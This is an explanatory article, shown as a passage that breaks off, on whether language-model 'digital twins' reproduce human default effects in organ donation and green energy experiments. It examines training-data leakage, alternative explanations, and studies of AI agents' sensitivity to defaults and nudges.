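# Do language models simulate human choices better when the experiment is well known? Default effects, training data and the validity of simulated subjects

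## What is a default effect, and how can a language model be used as a research subject?

A default is the option that takes effect when a person does nothing. For example, an office printer prints on one side of the page until somebody changes the setting. A default effect occurs when people choose an option more often because it is the default. People must act to get an option under an opt-in arrangement, and to avoid it under an opt-out arrangement. Researchers have found default effects in pension saving, car insurance, electricity contracts and organ donation, and the donation findings seem to have encouraged several countries to change their laws.

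Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from huge collections of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Social scientists have begun to use them in place of human subjects. They give the model the text of an experiment, ask how a person would answer, and analyse the answers as data. This is quick and cheap, and Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, add that a model does not get tired and can be given high-stakes or harmful scenarios without ethical risk. But the model may have learned from descriptions of the same experiment. Peng and colleagues ran two default experiments on real people and on simulated versions of those people. The simulated versions showed a strong default effect in a famous organ donation experiment and none in a lightly modified green energy experiment, while the real people showed the opposite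 pattern. The researchers suspected that the organ donation experiment was better represented in the model's training text.

### The organ donation and green energy experiments

In *Defaults and Donation Decisions* (2004), the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein describe an online experiment they first published in 2003. They asked 161 people whether they would be organ donors, using one of three versions of the question for each person. In the opt-in version, people imagined that they had just moved to a state where nobody was a donor by default, and they could keep that status or change it. The opt-out version was the same except that everybody in the new state was a donor by default. The neutral version had no default, so people had to choose.

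The treatment effect of an experiment is the difference in average outcome between its conditions. Here 42% agreed to donate under opt-in and 82% under opt-out, a treatment effect of 40 percentage points. In the neutral version 79% agreed, which was not significantly different from opt-out. So compared with having no default, the opt-in default seems to have lowered agreement, while the opt-out default raised it little. But the sample was small. If the three groups were of equal size, each had about 54 people, and the 40-point difference has a margin of error of about 17 points either way.

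Daniel Pichert and Konstantinos Katsikopoulos published the green energy experiment in 2008, and Sunstein and Reisch (2013) give its wording and results in *Automatically Green*. Participants chose between two electricity suppliers. EcoEnergy advertised clean power from renewable sources and a contribution to climate protection, while Acon advertised unbeatable prices. When Acon was the default, 57% stayed with it. When EcoEnergy was the default, 32% switched to Acon, and about the same share chose Acon when there was no default. The rest chose EcoEnergy in each case.

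| Experiment | Option studied | Opt-in | Opt-out | No default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organ donation | Becoming a donor | 42% | 82% | 79% |
| Green energy | Choosing EcoEnergy | 43% | 68% | about 68% |

In a companion experiment, the default also changed what people thought green power was worth. Participants would pay about 6.59 euros to switch to it, but wanted about 13 euros to give it up.

The two experiments share a paradigm, or reusable experimental design. Researchers tell some people that they already have a particular option and others that they do not, then count how many end up with it. The experiments differ in their stimulus, which is the exact text, numbers or images that participants see. The names EcoEnergy and Acon are part of the stimulus, so a researcher can replace them without changing the paradigm.

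### How much default effects vary

To test how widely defaults work, *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) statistically pooled 58 sets of results from earlier studies, with 73,675 participants in total. This meta-analysis expressed each result as Cohen's d, the difference between the opt-out and opt-in groups divided by the standard deviation of the answers. The average d was 0.68. When the choice was yes or no, the opt-out default raised uptake by an average of 27 percentage points.

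The effects varied very widely around that average. Of the 58 results, 46 showed a significant effect in the expected direction, ten showed no significant effect, and in two the default backfired. Jachimowicz and colleagues estimated that 98% of the variation reflected real differences between studies rather than sampling error. Nearly two thirds of the variation was between studies within the same article, so even one team studying one question often got effects of quite different sizes. The researchers could explain little of this variation. Defaults worked better in consumer choices and, less certainly, worse in environmental ones. Buying green electricity is both, so it is hard to say which pattern it should follow. Whether the choice was real or hypothetical explained none of the remaining variation.

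The same experiment can also produce different results in different groups of people. Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions*, cite a default study run in 11 participant pools. The effect was significant in ten of them, but its size ranged from a d of about 0.2 to about 0.9. The paper also cites a harmful default, where colonoscopy attendance was 22% lower when patients received an appointment by post than when they had to make one themselves.

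Researchers dispute whether such averages are too high because journals prefer positive results. For defaults, Jachimowicz and colleagues found signs of the opposite, with larger effects missing from the literature, though they advise caution about the test. The dispute is mostly about nudges in general, which include reminders and messages about what other people do as well as defaults. Szaszi and colleagues report that one review of nudges put the average d at 0.43, while three methods of correcting for publication bias brought it to between −0.01 and 0.08. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that an average near zero means little when the same statistical models show effects varying so widely around it. The same objection applies to large averages. It is not unusual for a sample of real people to show no default effect, so a language model that produced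 a strong one every time would agree with the literature as a whole but be wrong about many actual samples.

### Answers to a question and results of a policy

In organ donation, what people say they would do in a questionnaire differs greatly from what happens afterwards, which is what policy-makers care about. Johnson and Goldstein also compared consent rates across European countries, counting everyone who had opted in or, in opt-out countries, everyone who had not opted out. The rates in the two groups of countries were nearly 60 percentage points apart, with no overlap. For actual donations between 1991 and 2001, they controlled for religion, education and transplant facilities and found 16.4 donors per million people in opt-out countries, compared with 14.1 in opt-in countries, a difference of 16%.

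Later work casts doubt on even that. Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*, tracked countries before and after they changed the law, instead of comparing different countries, and found no rise that they could attribute to the switch. Their evidence is thin because only five of the 39 countries that had switched by 2019 could be included. The others lacked historical data or had presumed consent in practice before the law did, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in *Opt-out defaults do not increase donation rates*. *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults* compares six countries that switched between 2000 and 2023 with 18 that kept opt-in. Donations from deceased donors rose by 1.21 per million people, which may be chance, and donations from living donors fell by 4.59 per million. The review *Does changing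 defaults save lives* (2019) is more favourable to opt-out laws, but treats them as one factor among many and emphasises investment in the hospitals that recover and transplant the organs.

Defaults determine outcomes much more directly in electricity, because a household that does nothing receives the default power. The German supplier Energiedienst moved its customers to a green tariff in 1999, and about 94% stayed on it, according to Sunstein and Reisch, although that tariff was also cheaper than the old one. A Swiss field study of more than 200,000 households found that around 80% kept a green default, with little change over at least four years, according to the abstract quoted in Then Do Better's *Consumer green energy default choice is sticky*.

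A language model that answers the organ donation question makes a hypothetical choice, so its answers should be compared with those of people who answer the same question. Neither the high registration rates in opt-out countries nor the disappointing results of opt-out laws in hospitals are evidence of whether the simulated answers are accurate.

### How a simulated experiment works

To run the organ donation experiment on a language model, a researcher first puts the stimulus into a prompt (the text to which the model responds), keeping it as close as possible to what human participants read. Some stimuli have to be described in words. In a study of taste in home interiors, for example, Peng and colleagues showed people photographs of apartments and wardrobes and gave the model written descriptions of the same pictures.

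The persona comes next, and it describes the person whose answer the model should give. A language model prompted to answer a study as a person would is called a simulated participant. If the persona is empty, every simulated participant has the same prompt. The persona can also list demographic facts. Peng and colleagues used 14, including age, sex, income, religion and political party. Or it can contain one real person's earlier answers, which makes the simulated participant a digital twin. The twins in their study drew on *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a public dataset in which over 2,000 people answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other topics. Each twin's prompt contained about 128,000 characters of these answers, roughly the length of a short novel.

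The researcher then assigns each simulated participant to a condition, opt-in or opt-out, and collects an answer. The model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text and draws one according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can yield "yes" on one run and "no" on another. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw departs from the most likely continuation. When the persona is empty, simulated participants differ almost entirely because of this randomness. Digital twins should differ mostly because of their personas, and the researcher can give each twin the same condition as its human counterpart so that the two answers form a pair.

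Finally, as in any experiment, the researcher subtracts the share of donors under opt-in from the share under opt-out. The difference is the simulated treatment effect, which the researcher can compare with the human one.

This procedure doesn't change the model, because the persona is only in the prompt. Everything else that shapes the answer, such as information about how people feel about donating their organs, comes from the training data, the text from which the model learned. That text ends at a training cutoff, the date after which nothing was added. The 2003 experiment had become a standard example well before any recent cutoff. Jachimowicz and colleagues remark that a chart of organ donation in different countries, from the same 2003 article, often features prominently when people teach students and practitioners about defaults. Exposure here means how often, and in what form, an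 experiment or its result appears in the training data. Leakage occurs when a study's results enter that data, so that the model can repeat what it is supposed to predict.

Leakage may have affected the two earlier tests of digital twins. Peng and colleagues point out that these tests relied on a fairly narrow set of well-known experiments and surveys, which the model might have seen in training. One of them, *Twin-2K-500*, ran 16 classic experiments on its twins and reported that they reproduced most of the effects, though Peng and colleagues put the share at about half. A model can fail to give the textbook result even when the experiment is well known. In the experiment on sunk costs, the tendency to persist with something because one has already paid for it, the twins' effect ran in the opposite direction to the human one.

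### Three targets for a simulation

A simulation can be right in one sense and wrong in another. It may match the published result, such as the 82% and 42% reported in 2003, the average answer of people who are asked the same question now, or a particular person's answer.

The published result and the fresh average can differ because the original sample was small, the new participants come from another population, or opinions have changed in twenty years. A model that had memorised the 2003 experiment would match the article perfectly but could still be wrong about what people would choose today. A simulation can also match the fresh averages in two ways, in the level of agreement in each condition and in the gap between conditions, which is the treatment effect. If 40% of people agree under opt-in and 60% under opt-out, a simulation that gives 60% and 80% gets the treatment effect right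 but overestimates both levels by 20 points.

A model can reproduce a survey's average more accurately than another model while predicting individual answers less accurately. Suppose 60% of people say yes to a question. A model that answers yes for a random 60% of them reproduces the average exactly, but on average it matches only 52% of individual answers (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A model that answers yes for everybody matches 60% of individual answers but overestimates the share of people who say yes by 40 percentage points.

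Peng and colleagues measure individual accuracy on each question as

accuracy = 1 − (average distance between a person's answer and the twin's) / (range of the scale).

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy for that pair is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. This is less impressive than it sounds, because random answers to the study's questions already score 0.629. Digital twins averaged 0.748, and the same model with an empty persona averaged 0.734. The researchers therefore also report a correlation, which measures whether people who score high on a question have twins who score high on it. Averaged over 164 outcomes, the correlation was about 0.20, so the personal answers gave the model a modest ability to tell one person from another.

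### How new is a new experiment?

To test whether a model can do more than repeat its training data, researchers need experiments that are not in that data. An experiment can be new in several ways. The smallest change is to reword an existing one, such as by offering the same choice between a green and a cheap supplier under different company names. The exact text is then new, but the published result still applies, so a model that recognises the experiment can reproduce that result.

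Researchers can also use a familiar design to study a question for which nobody has yet published an answer. Sunstein and Reisch mention a Danish study in which more people accepted a smart electricity meter when the form had them tick a box to refuse it. A model trained before that study appeared could not have learned its result. But if the model had learned that people tend to stick with defaults, it would have guessed the direction correctly without knowing what Danes think about electricity meters. Likewise, using a study published after a model's training cutoff rules out leakage from the publication itself, though not from an earlier draft or a conference talk, and the model can still draw on what it knows about the paradigm.

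In a new paradigm, the design itself is unfamiliar, and the model has no standard result to draw on. The 19 studies of Peng and colleagues included both established paradigms from published research and new paradigms from unpublished research and newly designed studies. The boundary between established and new is not sharp, since most experiments on human choice resemble some earlier one. A researcher who calls a design new usually means that they cannot think of a similar one, but a language model has learned from far more of the literature than any one researcher has read, and that may include a similar design.

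## What happened when digital twins faced a famous default experiment and a modified one?

Peng and colleagues ran 19 substudies between April and June 2025 and published them in *Science Advances* in September 2026. One substudy consisted of the organ donation and green energy experiments. The 23 authors each brought questions from their own field, and one of them, Eric Johnson, had run the original organ donation experiment. Of the people in the *Twin-2K-500* panel, 1,784 took part in at least one substudy.

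### How the researchers set up the test

In the default substudy, 600 people answered the organ donation and green energy questions, half of them in each order. The researchers randomly assigned people to opt-in or opt-out and put each twin in the same condition as its human counterpart. They used the 2003 organ donation text word for word but changed the names of the two electricity companies in the green energy text. Neither task had a version without a default.

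The twins ran on GPT-4.1 (14 April 2025 version) at a temperature of 0.7. The prompt told the model to answer as the person described would, to stay consistent with that person's earlier answers, and to account for "human cognitive limitations, uncertainty, and biases". So if the model recognised a default experiment, the prompt also encouraged it to produce the bias that made the experiment famous. The researchers converted each person's survey into text and put it into the prompt, so the green energy question probably appeared close to the organ donation question. If anything, this should have made the green energy question easier to recognise as another test of defaults.

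### Organ donation

Under opt-out, 61% of people and 88% of their digital twins agreed to be donors, according to the appendix to the preprint by Peng and colleagues. Across both conditions, 59% of people and 71% of twins agreed. If the two conditions were the same size, about 57% of people and 54% of twins agreed under opt-in, so the opt-out default raised agreement by about 4 percentage points among people and 34 among twins. These opt-in rates and effects are calculated from rounded percentages, so each effect could be off by up to two points.

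Peng and colleagues tested the effects with a logistic regression, which works with odds, meaning the share of people who agree divided by the share who don't. They coded opt-out as +1 and opt-in as −1, so the two conditions are two units apart and the coefficient β measures half the difference in log-odds. The odds ratio, which is the odds under opt-out divided by the odds under opt-in, is therefore

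odds ratio = exp(2β).

The odds ratio was 1.2 for people (β = 0.09, not significant) and 6.3 for digital twins (β = 0.92). The derived percentages give almost the same odds ratios, so the assumption of equal groups seems safe.

The table compares these odds ratios with those of the original experiments. The odds ratios were calculated from the published coefficients and percentages, and the brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

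| | Organ donation | Green energy |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 6.3 | 2.8 |
| People in 2025 | 1.2 (0.87 to 1.6) | 2.7 (2.0 to 3.7) |
| Digital twins | 6.3 (4.1 to 9.7) | 1.3 (0.97 to 1.8) |

The twins' odds ratio for organ donation is the same as the one from 2003. This is partly luck, because the original sample was so small that the interval around its odds ratio runs from about 2.6 to 15. The twins agreed to donate more often than the original participants, by 12 percentage points under opt-in and 6 under opt-out, so they were not just repeating the published numbers. The model may have learned something more general, such as that an opt-out default makes far more people agree to donate.

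The human result has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the true effect in this population could range from a 4-point fall to a 12-point rise. That range is consistent with a modest default effect, but not with the 40-point effect in the original experiment or the 34-point effect among the twins.

It is not clear why the default had so little influence on people. Peng and colleagues found no significant relationship between how long people took to answer and how strongly the default affected them, which does not support haste as an explanation. The panel is not unusually resistant to bias either, since the same participants had reproduced nearly all of the classic results in *Twin-2K-500* and showed a clear default effect in the green energy task. Perhaps many of them had already made up their minds about organ donation.

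### Green energy

In the green energy task, people behaved much as the original participants had. Their β was 0.50, which gives an odds ratio of 2.7, compared with 2.8 in the original experiment. The twins' β was 0.14 (p = 0.08). If about half of each group chose the green supplier, these coefficients correspond to a treatment effect of roughly 24 percentage points for people and 7 for twins.

The twins' estimate for green energy was in the expected direction and slightly larger than the human estimate for organ donation, so it is a little too strong to say that they showed no default effect for green energy. But the coefficients for people and twins differed by 0.36 for green energy, about three times the standard error of the difference, and by 0.83 for organ donation, about six standard errors.

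On organ donation, the twins' results matched the published finding but not the results of the people they were meant to simulate. On green energy, where people did reproduce the published finding, the twins matched neither. The twins got the treatment effect wrong both times, but a researcher who checked them only against the literature would have counted one success and one failure.

### Individual choices

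The twins matched 58% of individual choices on organ donation and 69% on green energy. Peng and colleagues found both figures significantly better than the 50% expected from random guessing. But 50% is a weak baseline for organ donation. Because 59% of people agreed to donate, a program that always answered yes would have matched slightly more choices than the twins did. Even if the twins' answers had been unrelated to those of their human counterparts, the two groups' overall rates of agreeing to donate would have produced a match about 54% of the time.

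The green energy figure is more impressive, and Peng and colleagues regard it as a sign that the twins captured some of people's underlying preferences. So the twins were better at predicting who would choose the green supplier than at predicting how the default would change that choice. A twin can learn from a person's earlier answers that she cares about the environment without learning how easily a default would sway her.

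Across the whole project, twins given people's personal answers did little better than twins given only demographic facts. Individual accuracy rose by only 0.002, which was not significant. The correlation between people and their twins rose more clearly, from 0.145 to about 0.20. Some of the weakness lies in the personas themselves, because even a conventional statistical model trained on the same personal data and up to 650 human answers to the question being predicted had a correlation below 0.29.

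The twins' averages were also off, by 0.352 standard deviations on a typical outcome. Peng and colleagues calculate that this is about the error to expect from asking ten people. They tried other base models, including GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini, and none did better overall than GPT-4.1 at temperature zero.

### How new was the green energy task?

Peng and colleagues call the green energy task a "novel paradigm" in the main text of the preprint, an "unpublished paradigm" in the journal, and a slightly adapted version of the 2008 experiment in the appendix. The appendix description is more accurate, because the paradigm was 17 years old and the researchers had changed only the company names in the stimulus.

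If the paradigm had been new, the twins' failure would suggest that the model could not apply what it had learned about defaults to an unfamiliar kind of choice. But only the names were changed, so the failure has two other possible causes. The model might depend so heavily on exact wording that two new names made it fail. Or the green energy experiment might have been too obscure to appear much in the training data, in which case the twins would have failed with the original names too.

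Peng and colleagues write that the discrepancy "may stem from" greater representation of the organ donation paradigm in the training data, and that the modified energy options may have differed from the formats the model had commonly seen. In the journal article, they say leakage is "probably" why twins show an effect more strongly in well-known paradigms. They did not measure the model's exposure to either experiment. They preregistered the question of whether twins would show default effects, but arrived at the explanation after seeing the results.

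Almost any pattern of twin behaviour is easy to explain after the fact but harder to predict. The researchers asked 68 people, mostly academics, students and managers, to predict the results of five of the experiments, including the green energy one. They gave the average answers of people and twins in one condition and asked for the averages in the other. The actual effect fell within the 95% confidence interval of the average prediction in all five experiments for people, but in only two for twins.

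Exposure must also mean more than having knowledge of default effects. Peng and colleagues point out that such models can describe these effects accurately and cite the literature on them. If exposure is the explanation, the model must have had this knowledge and failed to use it when answering as a particular person choosing an electricity supplier.

### Other experiments in the same project

Several other substudies also used well-known designs, new material or both, so they give some idea of whether the default result is part of a pattern.

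Substudy 4 tested two effects that a third product can have on a choice between two others. In the attraction effect, the third product is clearly worse than one of the original two, and more people then choose that original. In the compromise effect, the third product is more extreme, which makes one of the originals look like a sensible middle option. Both effects have been in the marketing literature since the 1980s, but the researchers wrote new descriptions of printers, televisions and telephone plans that could not have been in the training data, and gave them to 501 people and their digital twins.

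People showed the attraction effect (β = 0.18), but the twins did not (β = −0.24, not significant). People showed no compromise effect on average, although the most attentive ones did show it. The additional product made the twins significantly less likely to choose the middle option (β = −0.54), which is the opposite of the compromise effect.

This fits the exposure explanation, since the twins failed to show familiar effects with unfamiliar products. But there is no matching test with the original products, so the twins might have failed with those too. The twins also strongly favoured the target, the product that the third option is supposed to help, from the start. Their odds of choosing it were about 17 times as high as people's. When nearly every twin already chooses the target, adding a third option can hardly make it more popular.

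Substudy 1 tested a way to reduce the spread of false news. Pennycook and colleagues reported in 2021 that people become more selective about the political headlines they share if they first judge the accuracy of an unrelated headline, or say whether they think it is important to share only accurate content. Peng and colleagues kept these two prompts but replaced the political headlines with 16 entertaining ones, such as a report of a stolen gold toilet. They asked 1,003 people and their digital twins to rate from 1 to 6 how likely they would be to share each headline.

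The prompts widened the gap between true and false headlines by only 0.05 and 0.03 points in people, neither significant, but by 0.61 and 0.44 points in twins. As with organ donation, the twins behaved like the participants in the published research, while real people did not.

This result fits less well with the idea that new wording stops the model from recognising an experiment. All 16 headlines were new, yet the published effect appeared, whereas two new names apparently made the effect disappear in the green energy task. But the prompts themselves were almost unchanged, and the model may have recognised those. Or it may not have needed to recognise anything. A question about accuracy strongly hints that accuracy matters, and the sources made the task easy, since the true headlines came with names like BBC News and the false ones with names like Reddit. Peng and colleagues suggest that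 people share entertaining stories because they are fun, and that this appeal does not affect a twin.

Two recent lines of research give conflicting evidence. In Substudy 6, people imagined wearing a luxury sweater on a night out and seeing many others in the same one. They estimated its price about 28% higher if it had a digital passport, an online record that proves who owns it. The twins' estimates were only about 4% higher, which was not a significant difference. The exposure explanation predicts this failure, because a model had little research on the effect to learn from. But in Substudy 18 the twins reproduced a finding published only in 2025, that people consider it less fair to target an advertisement at a demographic group than to show it to everyone. They also came close to the human averages. Many people would guess this result without having read the research, and presumably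 the model could too, so a correct answer about an obscure experiment doesn't show that the experiment was in the training data.

### Other explanations for the default result

The two default tasks differed in more than familiarity, most obviously in topic. Organ donation is a yes-or-no question about what happens to a person's body, and it gives almost no information except the default. The green energy question involves a trade-off between clean power and a low price, which provides a reason to choose a supplier regardless of the default. Elsewhere in the project, the twins tended to be more rational than people, which Peng and colleagues call hyper-rationality. A more rational twin would show a smaller default effect in the green energy task even if the original experiment appeared thousands of times in the model's training data.

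Another possible explanation is social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make one look good. Peng and colleagues use willingness to be an organ donor as an example of a socially desirable answer. Across the project, the twins' answers correlated less with people's on such questions, and the twins seemed more inclined to give the desirable answer. But a general tendency to give such answers would also have made the twins more willing to donate under opt-in, where about 54% of them agreed, compared with 57% of people. The twins agreed more often than people only under opt-out. They also chose the green supplier no more often than people did, although that choice looks good too.

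A narrower version of this explanation fits the organ donation data better. Perhaps the model treats removing oneself from a donor register as worse than failing to join it, just as some people judge a harmful act more severely than a harmful failure to act. But leaving a green supplier for a cheap one is also an act that harms society, so by the same reasoning the green energy task should show a default effect too, unless saving money is an acceptable excuse.

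The model's attitudes could also have influenced the answers. In other substudies, the twins were more willing than people to pay taxes for healthcare and more favourable to government regulation. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, describes a "blue-shift" in simulated people, with richer personas leading to more progressive answers. But support for organ donation would raise agreement in both conditions, just as a wish to look good would. A general progressive tilt should also have made the twins choose green energy more often than people did, but their rate was similar or slightly lower.

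The simulated answers may also have been too uniform. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), published by the Pew Research Center, reports that simulated survey respondents tend to give some answers almost unanimously. Similarly, when Peng and colleagues asked the twins about their parents' education, almost all said that their father had only completed high school. If the model slightly favours donating under opt-out, nearly identical twins could turn that slight preference into the 88% that the researchers observed. Such uniformity would exaggerate an effect that the model already has, but it wouldn't explain why the effect was so much smaller for green energy.

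The content of the personas is a more serious alternative explanation to exposure. The questions in *Twin-2K-500* include six about green values, four about whether a person is a tightwad or a spendthrift, and 40 decisions about whether to buy a product at a given price. From the answers, the model could often infer whether a person would prefer a clean or a cheap electricity supplier. There are also questions about empathy and concern for others, but none specifically about organ donation. The model therefore had much less relevant information for that choice, so the default could have had more influence.

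A simple calculation shows how large this difference could be. Suppose the default multiplies each twin's odds by 6.3 in both tasks. In the green energy task, suppose also that half the twins have personas that strongly favour the green supplier and the other half strongly favour the cheap one. The default might then raise the chance of choosing green from 88% to 98% in the first half and from 2% to 12% in the second. Uptake across the whole group would rise from 45% to 55%, an odds ratio of only about 1.5, which is within the confidence interval for the twins in the table. On these assumptions, the contrast between the two tasks could arise without any difference in exposure.

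The twins' 69% match with people's choices of supplier suggests that the personas carried useful information about this choice. But personas usually changed the model's answers less than this calculation assumes. On a scale from 0 to 1, full twins' answers differed by an average of 0.175 from those of the same model with an empty persona, and by 0.252 from those of their human counterparts. Green energy could be an exception because the personas contain so much relevant information. Running both tasks with an empty persona would show whether the default effect for green energy is larger without that information.

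### A design that would separate the explanations

Peng and colleagues tested a famous topic in its original wording and a less famous topic in altered wording, so we can't tell whether the topic or the wording made the difference. A better design would ask the twins both the organ donation question and the green energy question, each in the original wording and in a new one, with an opt-in and an opt-out condition for each version. The table shows the default effect that each explanation predicts for twins with full personas.

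| Explanation | Organ donation, original | Organ donation, altered | Green energy, original | Green energy, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar wording | Large | Small | Large | Small |
| Topic | Large | Large | Small | Small |
| Fame of the paradigm | Large | Large | Small | Small |
| Persona content | Large | Large | Small | Small |

The existing results fill only the first and last columns, where all four explanations make the same predictions. Results in the middle columns would distinguish the familiar wording explanation from the other three. To test whether persona content is responsible, researchers would repeat the experiment with empty personas. If it is, the green energy effect should grow.

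The effects of topic and fame are harder to separate, because the organ donation experiment is famous however it is worded. Researchers would need a little-known default experiment about organ donation and a famous one about something else, such as pension saving. If fame matters, the twins should show a large default effect in the pension experiment and a small one in the organ donation experiment. If the topic matters, the effect in the organ donation experiment should still be large.

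Real people would also have to answer every version. New wording can change what people do, and if the default effect shrank for them too, a smaller effect in the twins would be correct. Each version would need several rewordings, because a new company name might sound cheap, unreliable or green.

Samples of 600 would be large enough to detect a contrast like the one Peng and colleagues found, where the twins' coefficients in the two tasks differed by 0.78, with a standard error of about 0.14 for the difference. The quickest check would be to give the same 600 twins the green energy question with its original company names. A default effect close to the published one would suggest that the new names had kept the model from recognizing the experiment. If the effect stayed small, the new names could not be the main reason it was small.

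## Do models always underreact to defaults in unfamiliar formats?

In some other little-known experiments, many models followed the default more often than people did. This conflicts with the simplest reading of the twin results, that an unfamiliar format weakens the effect of defaults on models. If that were so, models should respond less than people to defaults in these experiments too.

### A game with hidden prizes

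Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, gave 14 language models a game that psychologists had designed for people. The player sees a table with a column for each basket and a row for each type of prize. The table shows how many points each type of prize is worth, but hides how many of them each basket contains. The player can uncover a cell for 2 points, and can uncover as many as they like before choosing a basket. The score for a game is

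score = (total value of the prizes in the chosen basket) − 2 × (number of cells uncovered).

For example, if prize A is worth 23 points and prize B is worth 7, a basket with five As and four Bs is worth 143 points. A player who uncovered three cells before choosing it scores 137.

In half of the games, the player can accept a default basket before uncovering anything. The default is the basket with the most prizes, regardless of what each type of prize is worth. A player who declines it plays the normal game and can still choose the same basket. The researchers measured how often players ended up with this basket when it was offered as the default and when it was not, and compared the models with people from the original experiment.

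| Player | No default offered | Default offered |
|---|---|---|
| People | 51% | 88% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 99% |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku, o3 Mini | Close to people | 100% |
| GPT-5 Mini | Close to people | 99% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Close to people | 94% |
| GPT-5, o3, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | Close to people | Not significantly different from people |

Seven of the 14 models took the default basket more often than people did. The gap is small in percentage points, because people already took it 88% of the time, but much larger in odds. The default multiplied people's odds of ending up with the basket by about 7, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's by more than 100.

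The models that resembled people were mostly the stronger reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. The amount of reasoning also mattered within one model. At its minimal reasoning setting, GPT-5 took the default basket 99% of the time. At its medium setting, which cost about 100 times as much to run, it took the default less often than people did. GPT-5 had the same training data at both settings, so exposure cannot explain the difference.

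Taking the default was a good strategy. People scored 161 points on average without a default and 175 with one. In an earlier version of the study, *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025), the four models that always took the default scored about 180. But they simulated people poorly, because people ended up with a different basket about one time in eight. Many models also followed worse advice. In another version of the game, the researchers suggested a basket at random and uncovered one of its better cells for free. People took an early suggestion 35% of the time, and eight of the models took it significantly more often.

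The prize game differs from the twin experiments in two ways. First, the prompts asked the model to play the game, not to answer as a particular person. Second, the player had to actively accept or decline the default. The instructions also called the default a recommended basket and explained that it pays the most when all prizes are equally valuable, which makes it closer to advice than to the default in the organ donation question.

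*Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) added personas to the same task in a small test. Without a persona, Llama 3.1 70B chose the basket 25% of the time when it was not the default and 68% when it was. This treatment effect was 43 percentage points, compared with 37 for people. When the prompt included one real person's answers to four questionnaires, the rate with the default rose to 84%, and the rate without it rose towards the human rate of 51%. If the rate without the default reached 51%, the treatment effect fell to 33 points, slightly below the human one. The researchers call this result preliminary, and it is based on only one person's profile.

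### How familiar was the prize game?

The prize game was probably much less familiar to the models than the organ donation experiment. The human results appeared in a psychology journal article, *Optimal Nudging for Cognitively Bounded Agents* (2023). An earlier paper, *Optimal nudging* (Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths, 2020), adapted Mouselab, a 1988 design in which people click to uncover hidden information. Psychologists have used Mouselab extensively, so the models may well have learned from descriptions of similar tables. But the 2020 experiment tested the effect of making some cells cheaper to uncover, not of setting a default.

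GPT-3.5 Turbo is the most informative case. It showed a far larger default effect than humans did, even though its training data ended in September 2021, two years before the article reporting the default results came out. It is therefore very unlikely to have been reproducing a published finding about this game.

However, part of an obscure experiment can be familiar. Many texts recommend one of several options and give a reason, even though few describe this game. A model could therefore have learned how people respond to recommendations without having seen the experiment or anything else about default effects.

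### Preselected groceries and pre-filled numbers

A preselected product in a web shop is a default in the ordinary sense. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a grocery shop from an earlier human experiment and had six language models operate it through a browser. On each of 3,600 visits, a model chose between two products in each of six categories, such as milk and pasta. In the default condition, the shop preselected one product in each pair, and the researchers varied which one.

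The models ended up with the preselected product about 92% of the time without reasoning and 86% with high reasoning, compared with 50% for the corresponding product in the control condition. The effect is larger by the measure used for opt-in and opt-out experiments, which compares an option's share when it is the default with its share when the alternative is the default. Without reasoning, a product's share averaged 92% when the shop preselected it and 8% when the shop preselected its rival, a difference of 84 percentage points. With high reasoning, the difference was 72 points. The average difference in human experiments with a yes-or-no choice is 27 points.

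That average comes from many other kinds of choice, and Halimeh and colleagues didn't test any people in their shop. People may also care little which of two packs of pasta they get, so they may keep whichever one the shop selected. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that the models overreacted, but it gives no sign that they ignored the default.

The wording of the prompt can matter more than the model. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, gave seven models two games in which four players share a resource. In one, each player takes 0 to 30 tokens from a common pool. In the other, each contributes 0 to 30 tokens to a project that succeeds only if the total reaches 60. The prompt contained a pre-filled number and one of four sentences about it. The table shows how much the default raised the probability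 that a model chose the pre-filled number, in percentage points, averaged over models and default values.

| How the prompt described the number | Taking game | Contributing game |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-selected, and the player can change it | 53 | 41 |
| Pre-filled, and the player may keep it or choose another | 70 | 43 |
| Shown by default, and the player can select any number | 42 | 15 |
| Suggested by the system, and the player can choose a preferred number | 70 | 32 |

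The last two descriptions leave the player equally free to choose, but the number had more influence when the system "suggests" it than when it appears "by default". If models followed defaults because the word "default" reminded them of research on default effects, the sentence containing it should have had a strong effect, but it had the weakest effect in both games.

The effect also varied greatly between games for the same model. With the first wording, the default raised the probability of the pre-filled number by an average of 63 points for GPT-5.4 in the taking game, but only 4 in the contributing game. For Llama 3.3, the increase was 35 points in the taking game and 96 in the contributing game. These differences are larger than the one between the twins' organ donation and green energy results, and neither game is a famous default experiment. The two models presumably learned from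 much of the same research literature, so it is hard to see how exposure to it could have produced opposite patterns.

### Cues on shopping pages

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) also tests cues that are not defaults but could work in a similar way. It introduces ABxLab, a tool that changes web pages before a model sees them. The researchers used it to add a line below one of two products in an online shop, such as a claim that the product was a best seller or that experts recommended it. They tested 17 models and asked 30 people to choose between the same pairs.

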